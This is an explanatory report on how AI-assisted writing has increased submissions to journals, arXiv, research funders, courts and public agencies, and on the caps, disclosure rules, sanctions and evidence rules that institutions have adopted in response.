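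Springer Nature, another large publisher, received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, over 30% more than the year before, and published 539,000 research articles. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, reports that journals using ScholarOne, a common system for handling manuscripts, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a rise of 17% the year before. arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, and its monthly total doubled over the next eight years, then doubled again in two. Avasthi notes that its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those last two years.

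AI is probably not the only cause. RELX's chief executive also mentioned more researchers, larger research budgets, and authors who prefer well-known journals because they worry about research integrity. He expects growth to slow to a little over 10% a year.

Publishers also count every submission separately, so a paper that three journals reject and a fourth accepts appears in the totals four times. Elsevier published about 21 articles for every 100 submissions in 2024 and 19 in 2025, so more authors had to try elsewhere, often at another of the same publisher's journals. Resubmitted papers may therefore account for some of the growth.

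### Fewer reviewers accept

Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, has published eight years of data on peer reviewers. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations to review a paper in 2018 and 22% in 2025, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). The pool of reviewers grew by 54% over that time, and the number of invitations more than doubled. Because of the lower acceptance rate, an editor now has to send 4.5 invitations to get one review, up from 2.3 (Silverchair, 2026).

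If invitations had exactly doubled, people would have agreed to write 44 reviews in 2025 for every 43 in 2018, and the average person in the pool would have accepted about a third fewer. Editors have found many more people to ask, but this has barely increased the supply of reviews.

The decline started well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI can't explain all of it. Silverchair describes a system under growing strain but not in collapse, and Silverchair's summary of the report warns that publishers, vendors and funders can all benefit from talk of a crisis. (Silverchair is a vendor itself.)

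### One journal's own files

The most detailed record comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. The four editors on its AI task force studied how AI was affecting the journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) covers all 6,957 first submissions between January 2021 and February 2026, along with 10,389 reviews. It includes the submissions the journal rejected, which studies of published papers leave out.

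Gartenberg and colleagues ran each abstract through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Its makers trained it to avoid flagging human text, even if this meant missing some AI text. In an independent test, it flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. Gartenberg and colleagues also scored the full text of 230 manuscripts. Those with very high abstract scores usually had high scores throughout, but for many papers the two scores didn't match. Pangram also can't detect whether AI wrote the analysis code or searched the literature, so a low score doesn't mean that the authors worked without AI.

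Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, excluding the final December of each period. This probably understates the change since ChatGPT's release, because the earlier period includes most of its first year. By comparison, submissions rose 20% during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the increase to AI. Papers with scores under 15% became less common while every other group grew, and by February 2026 most submissions showed some AI writing. But the fall in low-scoring papers means that some authors were using AI for papers they would have submitted anyway, so there are more AI-assisted papers than papers added by AI.

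#### Harder to read

The abstracts also became harder to read. By January 2026, their average score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length, was 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier. The score had hardly changed between 2013 and the arrival of ChatGPT. Abstracts with higher AI scores had more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization", but they also had fewer passive sentences, less hedging and more specific details, which most editors would count as improvements. The Flesch formula doesn't measure whether specialists find long words confusing, so the lower scores are stronger evidence that the prose became heavier than that it became worse.

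#### Rejected more often

The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. The last column includes only reviewed papers that editors had rejected or returned for revision.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected before review | Invited to revise | Invited to revise, among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% | 23% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% | 24% |
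| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% | 15% |

Light use of AI did not visibly hurt a paper's chances. Papers written mostly by AI did badly, and most of the difference came from editors rejecting them before peer review. Editors probably judged them on quality, since few would have been looking for AI during most of this period.

When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, readability still mattered, but papers with high AI scores were no more likely to be rejected than those with low scores. This suggests that AI scores partly identify authors whose papers would have struggled anyway.

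Teams working entirely in countries where English isn't the native language were 32 percentage points more likely to have a paper rejected before review. Using AI also didn't narrow the gap, though these teams might have gained most from it. Language may be only a small part of their difficulty, because topics, theories and methods also differ between countries.

#### Who did the extra work

Triage reduced the load on reviewers. Papers with scores over 70% made up 10% of submissions but only 6% of those that editors sent out for review. Editors took on the extra work instead. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to about 60, all of them volunteers. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. An institution can handle a 42% rise by recruiting more editors once or twice, but it will eventually run out of qualified people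 willing to help.

Reviewers have started using AI too. More than 30% of recent reviews contained some AI writing, and these focused more on theory and less on data than the same reviewers' other reports. Papers that received such reviews were rejected about as often as other papers, perhaps because editors relied on the other reviewers.

Papers rejected by one journal can still be published in another. Of the 412 rejected papers with scores over 70%, 1.9% (about 8 papers) had already appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% (about 33 papers) of those with scores under 15%. None was in a selective journal. These numbers are small, and many other rejected papers are probably still under review.

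#### Career incentives

Gartenberg and colleagues also tested whether pressure to publish was driving the surge. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less strongly.

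After ChatGPT's release, the responsive schools each sent the journal about 1.2 more papers a year than the others. All of the difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference falls to about 0.8 papers a year. Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of incentives noisy, and a school that responded strongly to a ranking in 2005 may differ from its match in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the idea that AI makes papers easier to write and that career rules determine how many people take advantage of this.

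### More preprints, and polish that misleads

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science). They used a detector to find when each author first seemed to use a language model, and compared that author's later output with that of authors who hadn't started. Those who seemed to use one posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, the figure Gartenberg and colleagues cite, and over 50% more on the other two servers. The increases were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who write in a second language more often than most.

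The method could exaggerate the effect. Someone who posts ten abstracts gives the detector ten chances to flag one, so the method will tend to classify productive people as AI users. People may also start using AI because they have a lot of results to write up. An increase of a third or more seems too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it doesn't measure what would happen if researchers were randomly given AI.

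Kusumegi and colleagues looked at whether complex writing predicted that a preprint would later appear in a journal or conference. Among papers that people seemed to have written themselves, those with more complex language were more likely to be published, but among papers written with AI, those with the most complex language were less likely to be. Complex prose would now mislead an editor who had learned over years to associate it with good research.

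Kusumegi and colleagues treated complex language as a traditional sign of quality, while Gartenberg and colleagues, in *Organization Science*, treated it as bad writing. Both still found that it stopped being a good sign once AI could produce it. The two studies differ on what AI does for people writing in a second language. These writers produced many more preprints in the Kusumegi study, but didn't get past the editors more easily in the Gartenberg study. AI may increase their output without getting them equal treatment from reviewers.

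### Funders

Research funders are receiving more applications too. The Research on Research Institute, which studies how science funding works, collected figures from 12 funders around the world. Applications to these funders were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for early-career researchers rose by 142%.

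Unless budgets grow along with applications, each applicant's chances fall. A scheme that used to fund 20% of applications can fund fewer than 13% after a 57% rise in applications, and about 8% after a 142% rise. A researcher who needs one grant then has to write an average of eight or twelve applications instead of five, which increases the number of applications again.

The applications also seem to have improved. Only 5% fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. This makes the reviewers' task harder. If 20% were still failing in 2022, then nearly three times as many fellowship applications passed in 2025 as in 2022. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote up the analysis in *Nature*, expect reviewers to make "largely arbitrary choices" among good proposals. The higher scores may reflect better writing more than better projects, and the figures can't separate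 the two.

Rees and Wilsdon say it isn't yet possible to establish how far AI caused either change. There were other possible causes in the same years, such as the 2025 cuts to American science, which gave researchers in the US a new reason to look for money in Europe.

One suggestion is that funders should judge researchers more and their proposals less, using AI to compare applicants' publications, collaborations and careers. Employers made a similar change when cover letters lost their value. A career takes longer to build than a proposal takes to write, so it is harder to fake. But researchers who have just finished a doctorate have little to show, and AI is making publication lists longer too. Funders who adopt this idea would need to reserve some money for newcomers or judge them separately.

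### arXiv's access limits

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year. The first change was the autumn 2025 rule that review articles and position papers must already have passed peer review, which applies only in its computer science section. Authors must show that a journal or conference has accepted the paper, and arXiv will probably reject it if they don't, according to a summary of the announcement, which arXiv published under the name dw64. The rule asks for better evidence, but to arXiv's moderators it works as an access limit, since most of these papers now have to go somewhere else first. It covers two kinds of paper that someone can write without collecting any data.

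In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to have an endorsement from an established arXiv author as well as a university email address, which used to be enough on its own (Gault 2026). A doctoral student whose supervisor posts there regularly will hardly notice the change, but it is an obstacle for newcomers without such a connection. In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, and in October it introduced the cap.

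arXiv's cap allows each person two new submissions per calendar month in any subject, with at most three in progress at once. Rejected papers count toward the two. Revised versions of an existing paper don't, though after the fifth version an author can post only one a week. The limit of three in progress dates from 2024, according to Wen (2026), and monthly submissions have doubled since then.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up far more than their share of moderators' time. This could delay good papers by others for days or weeks. That is the best argument for a cap, which would limit the heaviest users and affect almost nobody else. arXiv also complains of "salami" papers, several thin articles cut from one study. A cap gives their authors a reason to combine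 them, but only if they would otherwise submit more than 24 papers a year.

In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received about as many papers per day as in September, going by the total in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. That isn't surprising if few authors submit many papers. If 500 people had each been sending six papers a month, the cap would have removed 2,000 papers, or 5% of September's total, and ordinary growth could hide a fall of that size. The cap might still have saved moderators considerable time if those were the worst papers. To show whether it did, arXiv would have to publish how many authors reached the limit, how often their co-authors submitted for them, and whether moderators' queues got shorter.

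The cap could also delay honest work. An author with five finished papers on 1 January can post two immediately, two in February and the last in March. That two-month wait matters in a field where several groups are racing to the same result. A team of five can avoid it because its members can submit ten papers a month between them, but a researcher working alone can't.

### The NIH's limit on applications

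The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, announced its own cap on applications in July 2025, after one investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, it has accepted no more than six applications per calendar year from any one lead investigator. New applications, renewals and resubmissions all count towards the six. A joint application counts towards the limit of every lead investigator on it.

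Few researchers applied more than six times a year, so the cap mainly affects the leaders of large laboratories. Suppose each application has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others. Going from ten applications to six lowers the chance of winning at least one grant from 89% to 74%. If the success rate is 10%, the chance falls from 65% to 47%. The cap therefore lowers a prolific applicant's chances more when money is scarce, which is also when people most want to apply often. Newcomers rarely have six projects ready and should gain slightly from the reduced competition.

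In Lawford's model, a limit like this makes applicants choose their best ideas. We don't know whether it has done so at the NIH. The agency's budget, staff and priorities were changing drastically in the same period, and the government shut down for six weeks soon after the rule took effect. A before-and-after count of applications couldn't separate the limit's effect from the effects of these other changes.

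The same announcement made applications ineligible for funding if AI had substantially developed them. Rees and Wilsdon call this kind of ban "impossible to enforce", according to Times Higher Education. The cap is much easier to enforce, because the agency only has to count applications and know who sent them.

### Extra validation for papers that mine public data

Some journals have responded to papers that report associations in public health datasets by asking for different evidence. For decades, the US government's NHANES programme has surveyed and physically examined thousands of people a year, and anyone can download the results. An author can choose a disease and a possible risk factor, such as depression and a vitamin level, test whether they are associated, and publish the result. Software can produce such papers almost without help, since the data already exist and the text follows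 a formula.

Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 of these single-factor papers in the medical literature. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024. After they corrected for the number of associations tested in 28 papers about depression, only 13 of the results remained statistically significant. The researchers didn't show that AI wrote the papers. Companies that sell ready-made manuscripts could have produced them without AI, and the growth began before 2024.

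Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, has required authors who rely on public health datasets to provide additional validation, for example by confirming the result in an independent group of patients. A false association has about a 5% chance of passing an ordinary significance test, so if authors test 1,000 false associations, about 50 will look real. If each must also reach significance in the same direction in a second group, only one or two will pass. Reading the extra result is far less work for a reviewer than trying to find the flaw in 50 papers.

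How well the rule works depends on where the second dataset comes from. South Korea runs a survey modelled on the American one, and Britain has a database of half a million volunteers. If these count as validation, software can search several datasets at once and report whichever two agree. An author who tests 40,000 false associations in two public datasets will again find about 50 that pass in both. A requirement for new patients or new laboratory measurements would be much harder to meet in bulk, but it would exclude honest researchers who can't afford them, including many who could enter the field only because the data was free.

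A journal could instead ask authors to register their question before they download the data. Registration is a weaker safeguard with public datasets than with a new trial, because nobody can prove that the authors hadn't already looked at the data.

### Disclosure rules and bans

The mildest response is to make authors say how they used AI. arXiv requires them to report any significant use of tools that generate text, doesn't allow them to list such a tool as an author, and holds every author responsible for everything in the paper. Most journals have similar policies.

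These rules seem to have had little effect on behaviour. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025) studied more than 5,000 journals, about 70% of which had adopted an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure. AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. In a sample of 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use. Many authors had presumably used AI only to correct their grammar, which some policies exempt, but even so, 0.1% is far below any plausible estimate of AI use.

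Requiring authors to disclose AI use wouldn't save reviewers much time, even if everyone complied. A reviewer who knows that AI wrote the introduction still has to check whether the results are correct. Disclosure would help more if editors knew which uses of AI were associated with errors, and they could eventually learn that from honest disclosures. At present, though, authors who expect suspicion have a reason not to disclose.

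arXiv's one-year ban concentrates on mistakes instead. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist and notes that the model left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. A detector's score would be a poor substitute. With 40,000 submissions a month, a program that wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000 could accuse 40 innocent authors every month. A false reference is much better evidence, because anyone can look it up, and the author is at fault for not checking whether or not AI invented it.

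Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Authors can also run the same check before submitting and remove the false references. This would slightly improve the papers, but moderators would lose one of the quickest ways to recognise a careless one.

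Data on how people responded exist for very few of these rules. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records. It found good evidence that submissions had grown and that institutions had introduced new rules, but much less evidence on how authors adapted to them. The paper warns against treating a rule's adoption as proof that it deters anyone. The easiest way to get this data would be for institutions to introduce rules in some subjects before others. arXiv, for example, could have applied its cap to half of its categories first and compared moderators' workloads between the two halves after three months.

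## Courts and public agencies: caseloads, complaints and new rules

arXiv can make an author wait until next month. Courts and public agencies have less freedom, because they generally have to consider whatever people are entitled to send them.

### What public bodies report

The broadest evidence is the collection of 84 suspected cases by Schmitz and colleagues. They covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and housing. A language model searched the web for services that might be affected and suggested 2,288. Language models then researched the candidates, and a person checked the results. A service had to meet three criteria:

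- AI could plausibly make the service easier to use in some specific way, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- Official statements or another good source described a change in demand that fitted this explanation. Rising numbers alone weren't enough.
- The government or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Of the candidate cases, 84 passed, or fewer than 4%. These cases came from 11 jurisdictions, and in 58 of them government officials themselves blamed AI. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, complaints to regulators for ten and benefits for nine.

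Submissions had become longer or more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%). Both had happened in 42 cases, so only eight services were getting more submissions without also getting longer or more complex ones. In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write the text and did the rest themselves. This may partly reflect what officials notice, since they can recognise chatbot prose in a letter but can't tell whether AI helped someone fill in a form.

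The collection can't show that AI caused the surges. Demand for public services changes for many reasons, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. Only 25 cases have yearly figures. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for services with a problem, so we can't use their 84 cases to estimate what share of services have one. Officials may also blame AI for a backlog because it is a convenient explanation.

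So far the strain seems moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets, but less disruption than mass comment campaigns caused before AI. The more serious cases include lawsuits and objections to tax valuations, where a successful claim is worth money or forces officials to act. Difficult paperwork used to limit how many people filed them.

### How agencies have responded

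Governments responded in 56% of the cases, sometimes just by publishing advice on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25%), made it harder to submit in 14 (17%) and redesigned part of the service in 13 (15%). Schmitz and colleagues think these responses have worked so far, but didn't measure their effects.

Most of the AI tools do one small job each. In Britain, for example, software analyses public comments on local development plans. Because a chatbot can word every letter differently, the software now has to group letters by argument, not just by identical wording. This saves a lot of reading, but the software could put a letter containing an important new fact in the wrong group.

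Measures that make it harder to submit comments or objections differ in whom they affect. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan. In the Netherlands, a reform stopped intermediary companies from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations. Homeowners can still object, but the companies have less reason to object in bulk on their behalf.

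Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Opposition politicians called the plan undemocratic. A $30 fee, for example, would probably stop someone from sending 500 automated requests, since they would have to pay $15,000. But a pensioner who wants one document would also have to pay $30. The government could avoid this by giving everyone a few free requests a year, as long as it can check who is asking.

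British regulators have a similar problem with complaints. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* reports that public bodies are getting more complaints and longer ones. Etherington (2026), in *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem*, explains that someone can now send a regulator several rounds of detailed legal argument, each within minutes of getting a reply. The regulator has to consider all of it but doesn't have to answer every point, which saves officials more writing than reading because they still have to read each point to tell whether it's relevant.

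Etherington also advises regulators to rely less on how well people write and more on documents from the time of the events. This quality demand can reduce reading if the official starts with those documents. Interviews can help too, although they take time. For example, a nurse facing discipline often submits a written reflection to show that she understands her mistake. A chatbot can write a convincing one, so the regulator may learn more from an hour of questions than from another ten pages.

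### More lawsuits without lawyers

The best figures come from US federal courts, where people can sue without a lawyer (*pro se*). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers about 4.6 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. It also draws on 46 million *docket entries*, the lines in a court's record that list each filing, order and hearing.

| Self-represented cases | Before ChatGPT | Since |
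|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 (year to September 2025) |
| Share of civil cases | about 11% | 16.8% (same year) |
| Docket entries per case in first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Dismissed by the judge* | 60% | 63% |
| Settled* | 20% | 23% |
| Lost* | 19% | 13% |
| Won* | under 1% | under 1% |

*Share of cases that ended within 180 days and had a clear outcome.

The rise in self-representation came almost entirely from plaintiffs. It was largest in the kinds of cases that people already often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure. Shah and Levy found hardly any change in patent and securities cases, which need expert witnesses and long preparation. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

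Shah and Levy also ran the Pangram AI-text detector on 200 complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) from each year. It flagged AI text in one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints that lawyers wrote, so these figures don't measure how many self-represented people used AI.

#### Is AI the cause?

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no unaffected comparison group, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they neglected other causes. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. Federal agencies also cut back on enforcement in 2025, which left more people to bring their own cases.

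The debt explanation fits poorly with the data on who is suing. People sued over debts are defendants, and the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Debtors can also sue lenders, but earlier hard times did not produce a similar increase. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the self-represented share in the 89 main federal districts stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022, a period that includes the Great Recession. The enforcement cuts may explain some of the increase in 2025, but the share had already reached 14.5% in 2024.

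Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, partly because nobody had tested Pangram on legal documents. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 800 older complaints, which is a fairly good test of it on such documents. That result, the timing of the rise and the types of case involved make AI the most likely main cause, though we can't say how much of the rise is due to it.

Some of these plaintiffs would have hired a lawyer before. Cases with lawyers have fallen by 3% since 2019, while self-represented cases have risen by 62%, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. That is about 6,000 fewer cases with lawyers and about 16,000 more without. If all 6,000 were plaintiffs who used AI instead of a lawyer, switching would explain around 40% of the rise. The true share could be much lower, because *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that lawyers' cases in one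 large category began to decline before ChatGPT.

#### More work in the same time

In spring 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court than before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose 38%, so the number of cases must have risen about 87%. Lawyers also filed more, with 23% more entries per case. Docket entries are a rough measure of work, since a scheduling notice counts as much as a forty-page motion.

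The extra filings had not visibly delayed cases by mid-2025. The share that ended within 180 days stayed in its old range. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and it has added few since 1990. Perhaps the courts had time to spare, or their staff handled the extra work.

Judges may also be spending less time on each filing, which would be a worrying way to avoid a backlog. When patent examiners had fewer hours per application, they approved more patents that failed abroad. Courts might make more mistakes in the same way, and the figures on case length wouldn't show it.

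### Do AI-assisted claims succeed as often?

Shah and Levy found little change in the share of self-represented cases that fail, as the table shows. If AI had mainly encouraged people with hopeless claims, that share should have risen. The new cases therefore seem to be about as strong as the old ones, at least among those that end within six months. Most of the old ones were weak or badly presented, so most of the new ones probably are too.

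Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. For each additional settlement, judges dismissed two or three more cases. Whether the additional settlements were worth the additional dismissals depends on what people got from the settlements, which the records don't show.

Cohen-Sasson directly compared AI-assisted complaints with others, using 12,842 complaints filed by self-represented litigants in civil rights and certain other cases based on federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on how even its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was, and how often it used words common in AI-generated text. About 14% more of the freely written complaints crossed the "AI-flagged" threshold after ChatGPT's release than before it. Some people write this way without AI, so the flag will be wrong about some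 complaints.

Among freely written complaints whose cases had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of those flagged for AI use and 53.6% of the others. More of the flagged cases also ended before the defendant had answered (48% against 39%). Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases in which the court clearly ruled for one side, and 28 of the 333 unflagged ones, but these counts are far too small to show whether AI affects the chance of winning.

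The difference in dismissals may partly reflect the age of the cases. AI use grew quickly, so the flagged complaints are newer on average. When a case ends within a few months, the reason is usually a dismissal or something similarly quick. Many of the stronger new cases are still open, so they don't appear in the comparison. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by tracking every case for the same 180 days, but Cohen-Sasson's main comparison doesn't use a fixed period.

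AI could also help people even if cases brought with it do worse on average. Someone with a doubtful claim may sue only because a chatbot makes it easy, and their complaint could be better than it would have been without AI but still worse than the typical one. To separate these effects, a legal aid centre could offer an AI tool to a random half of its visitors and compare the claims of everyone in the two groups.

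The evidence on who benefits is also mixed. People who can't afford the $405 filing fee can ask the court to waive it. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% to 36%, so the surge isn't mainly among the poorest. But the number with a waiver still rose by about 30% because the total grew. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said more people are getting into court but it's "sort of unclear" whether they are getting more justice.

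Access to court can be valuable even to people who lose, because someone with authority has heard them. But if judges can't keep up, everyone else in the queue waits longer. So far, access to filing in federal courts has clearly increased, with a modest number of additional settlements and no measurable delay.

#### German social courts

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance, may be under more pressure. Schmitz and colleagues report that caseloads at some of these courts rose by 55% in 2025, and that the courts largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some of the letters had more than 4,000 pages, which would take a judge about 67 hours to read at a minute a page.

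People there now challenge decisions that cost them a lot of money more often, because it has become easy. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these challenges are more likely to succeed. Even at the same success rate, 55% more claims would mean 55% more people getting a wrong decision corrected. But if the courts have no more judges, each claim gets about a third less time, which may be too little for the judge to notice which decisions were wrong.

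### Invented citations

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, now keeps a database of similar decisions from around the world. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), and to 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

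The quarterly numbers have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin had found only 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November. Some of this decline is probably due to delays in finding cases. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, but it had only 690 in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin must have added many of the older ones later. The same will probably happen with the most recent quarters.

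Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The totals support the latter view. The third quarter's 376 cases come from courts in many countries, while US federal courts alone receive about 10,000 self-represented lawsuits in an average quarter. But the database counts court decisions rather than filings, so it misses any invented citation that nobody noticed.

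AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study typically had 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would have 30 citations instead of 22. If the judge's staff look up every one, the extra citations add work even when they're all genuine. A real citation that doesn't support the argument also takes longer to spot than an invented one.

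### Which court rules reduce reading

#### Certification

Most US district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI, according to Shah and Levy. Like journals' disclosure rules, the certification adds a statement to the file but saves almost no checking, and most lawyers will soon give the same answer.

Requiring filers to certify that their citations are correct is more useful. One US state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. This makes the person who chose the citations responsible for checking them. A careless filer may still sign without looking, so the judge can't simply trust the certificate, but the filer can no longer use not knowing about the errors as an excuse.

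Software can check whether a citation exists. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this, and South Korea has introduced a service for checking whether case numbers are genuine. If a court ran a check like this on every filing as it arrived, it could return those with invented cases before a judge opened them. Judges would have less to read, and honest filers would hardly notice the check.

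#### Sanctions

Courts can also punish people for false citations. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge found invented or inaccurate citations in three filings by a California lawyer. The judge barred the lawyer from the case and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs.

Each sanction initially adds to the court's work. The judge has to look up the citations, ask for an explanation and write a decision, none of which brings the original dispute closer to an end. The court gets that time back only if the sanction makes other people more careful. Lawyers have good reason to be careful, because they can lose clients and eventually their licence. But Hicks points out that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They have no licence to lose, often have little money,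 and may never have heard of the sanctions.

#### Page limits and forms

A page limit shortens each document the judge has to read, but it doesn't limit the number of documents, which has been growing. Someone who can't fit an argument into one twenty-page motion can file three. A limit on total pages for the whole case would work better, with exceptions for good reason.

Page limits can also hurt people who can't tell which facts matter. A lawyer knows what to leave out, but a tenant might fill all twenty pages with complaints about the landlord's rudeness and never mention the eviction notice. Because AI can shorten a document as easily as it can lengthen one, it could help these people.

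A form may help more than a limit because it shows people what information the court needs. Federal courts already publish complaint templates for many common kinds of lawsuit. In Cohen-Sasson's study, the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting rose by about 4 percentage points among those filed on forms and 14 points among freely written ones. People using forms may have used AI less, or the forms' standard wording may have made it harder to detect. Either way, a clerk can find the relevant facts more quickly when they're always in the same box.

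#### Filing restrictions

Courts can require someone with a history of abusive lawsuits to get permission before filing another. The judge then reads a short request instead of a full case. This works well against a person who files dozens of lawsuits, which AI makes easier to do.

Restricting litigants for past abuse wouldn't do much about the current surge. About 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who hadn't appeared before in Cohen-Sasson's sample, compared with 70% of the others. Some may have sued elsewhere, but most seem to be newcomers, whom a court can't restrict for past abuse. Restricting everyone would take away the access that AI has given newcomers.

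#### Giving judges more help

Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist district judges, or to a new lower court that would use AI for most of the initial sorting. They also suggest relaxing the judiciary's guidance against using AI to draft opinions. These changes could let courts handle more filings, but they wouldn't make the filings shorter, so drafting help would be least useful to judges whose main problem is the amount of reading.

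### Proposed Rule 707

The rules so far concern what people write to a court, but a proposed US rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would cover what they can use to prove their case. Suppose a patient sues a doctor for missing a tumour. If a radiologist testifies that the tumour was visible on the scan, the judge applies Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses. The testimony has to help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods properly applied to the case.

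The patient's lawyer might instead submit a report from an AI diagnostic program, without any expert to explain it. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, Rule 707 would require the report to pass the same four tests. Simple instruments such as thermometers would be exempt. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), says no current rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

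Rule 707 would impose a quality requirement, which would add work for the judge in each case where it applied. Both sides might bring experts to argue about how the program was built and how often it makes mistakes. But the court could exclude an unreliable report before it misled a jury. Because complaints and legal arguments aren't evidence, the rule wouldn't shorten them or reduce the surge in filings.

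The advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposed rule, with the Justice Department casting the only vote against. During the public comment period, the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). An association of trial lawyers feared the rule would make it harder to use ordinary evidence such as location data and surveillance video. Other critics pointed out that hiring experts on AI is expensive, which favours the richer side. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered the problem.

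Some critics thought the rule too narrow because it would apply only when people admit that a machine produced the evidence. Someone who submitted a fake video as real would escape it. The committee has been considering deepfakes separately. When a video may be a deepfake, the court needs to know where it came from, and testing the software's reliability wouldn't help.

In June 2026 the committee that supervises the federal rules sent proposed Rule 707 back for further study. The advisory committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, in the words of Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The rule isn't in force, so judges must use the existing ones.

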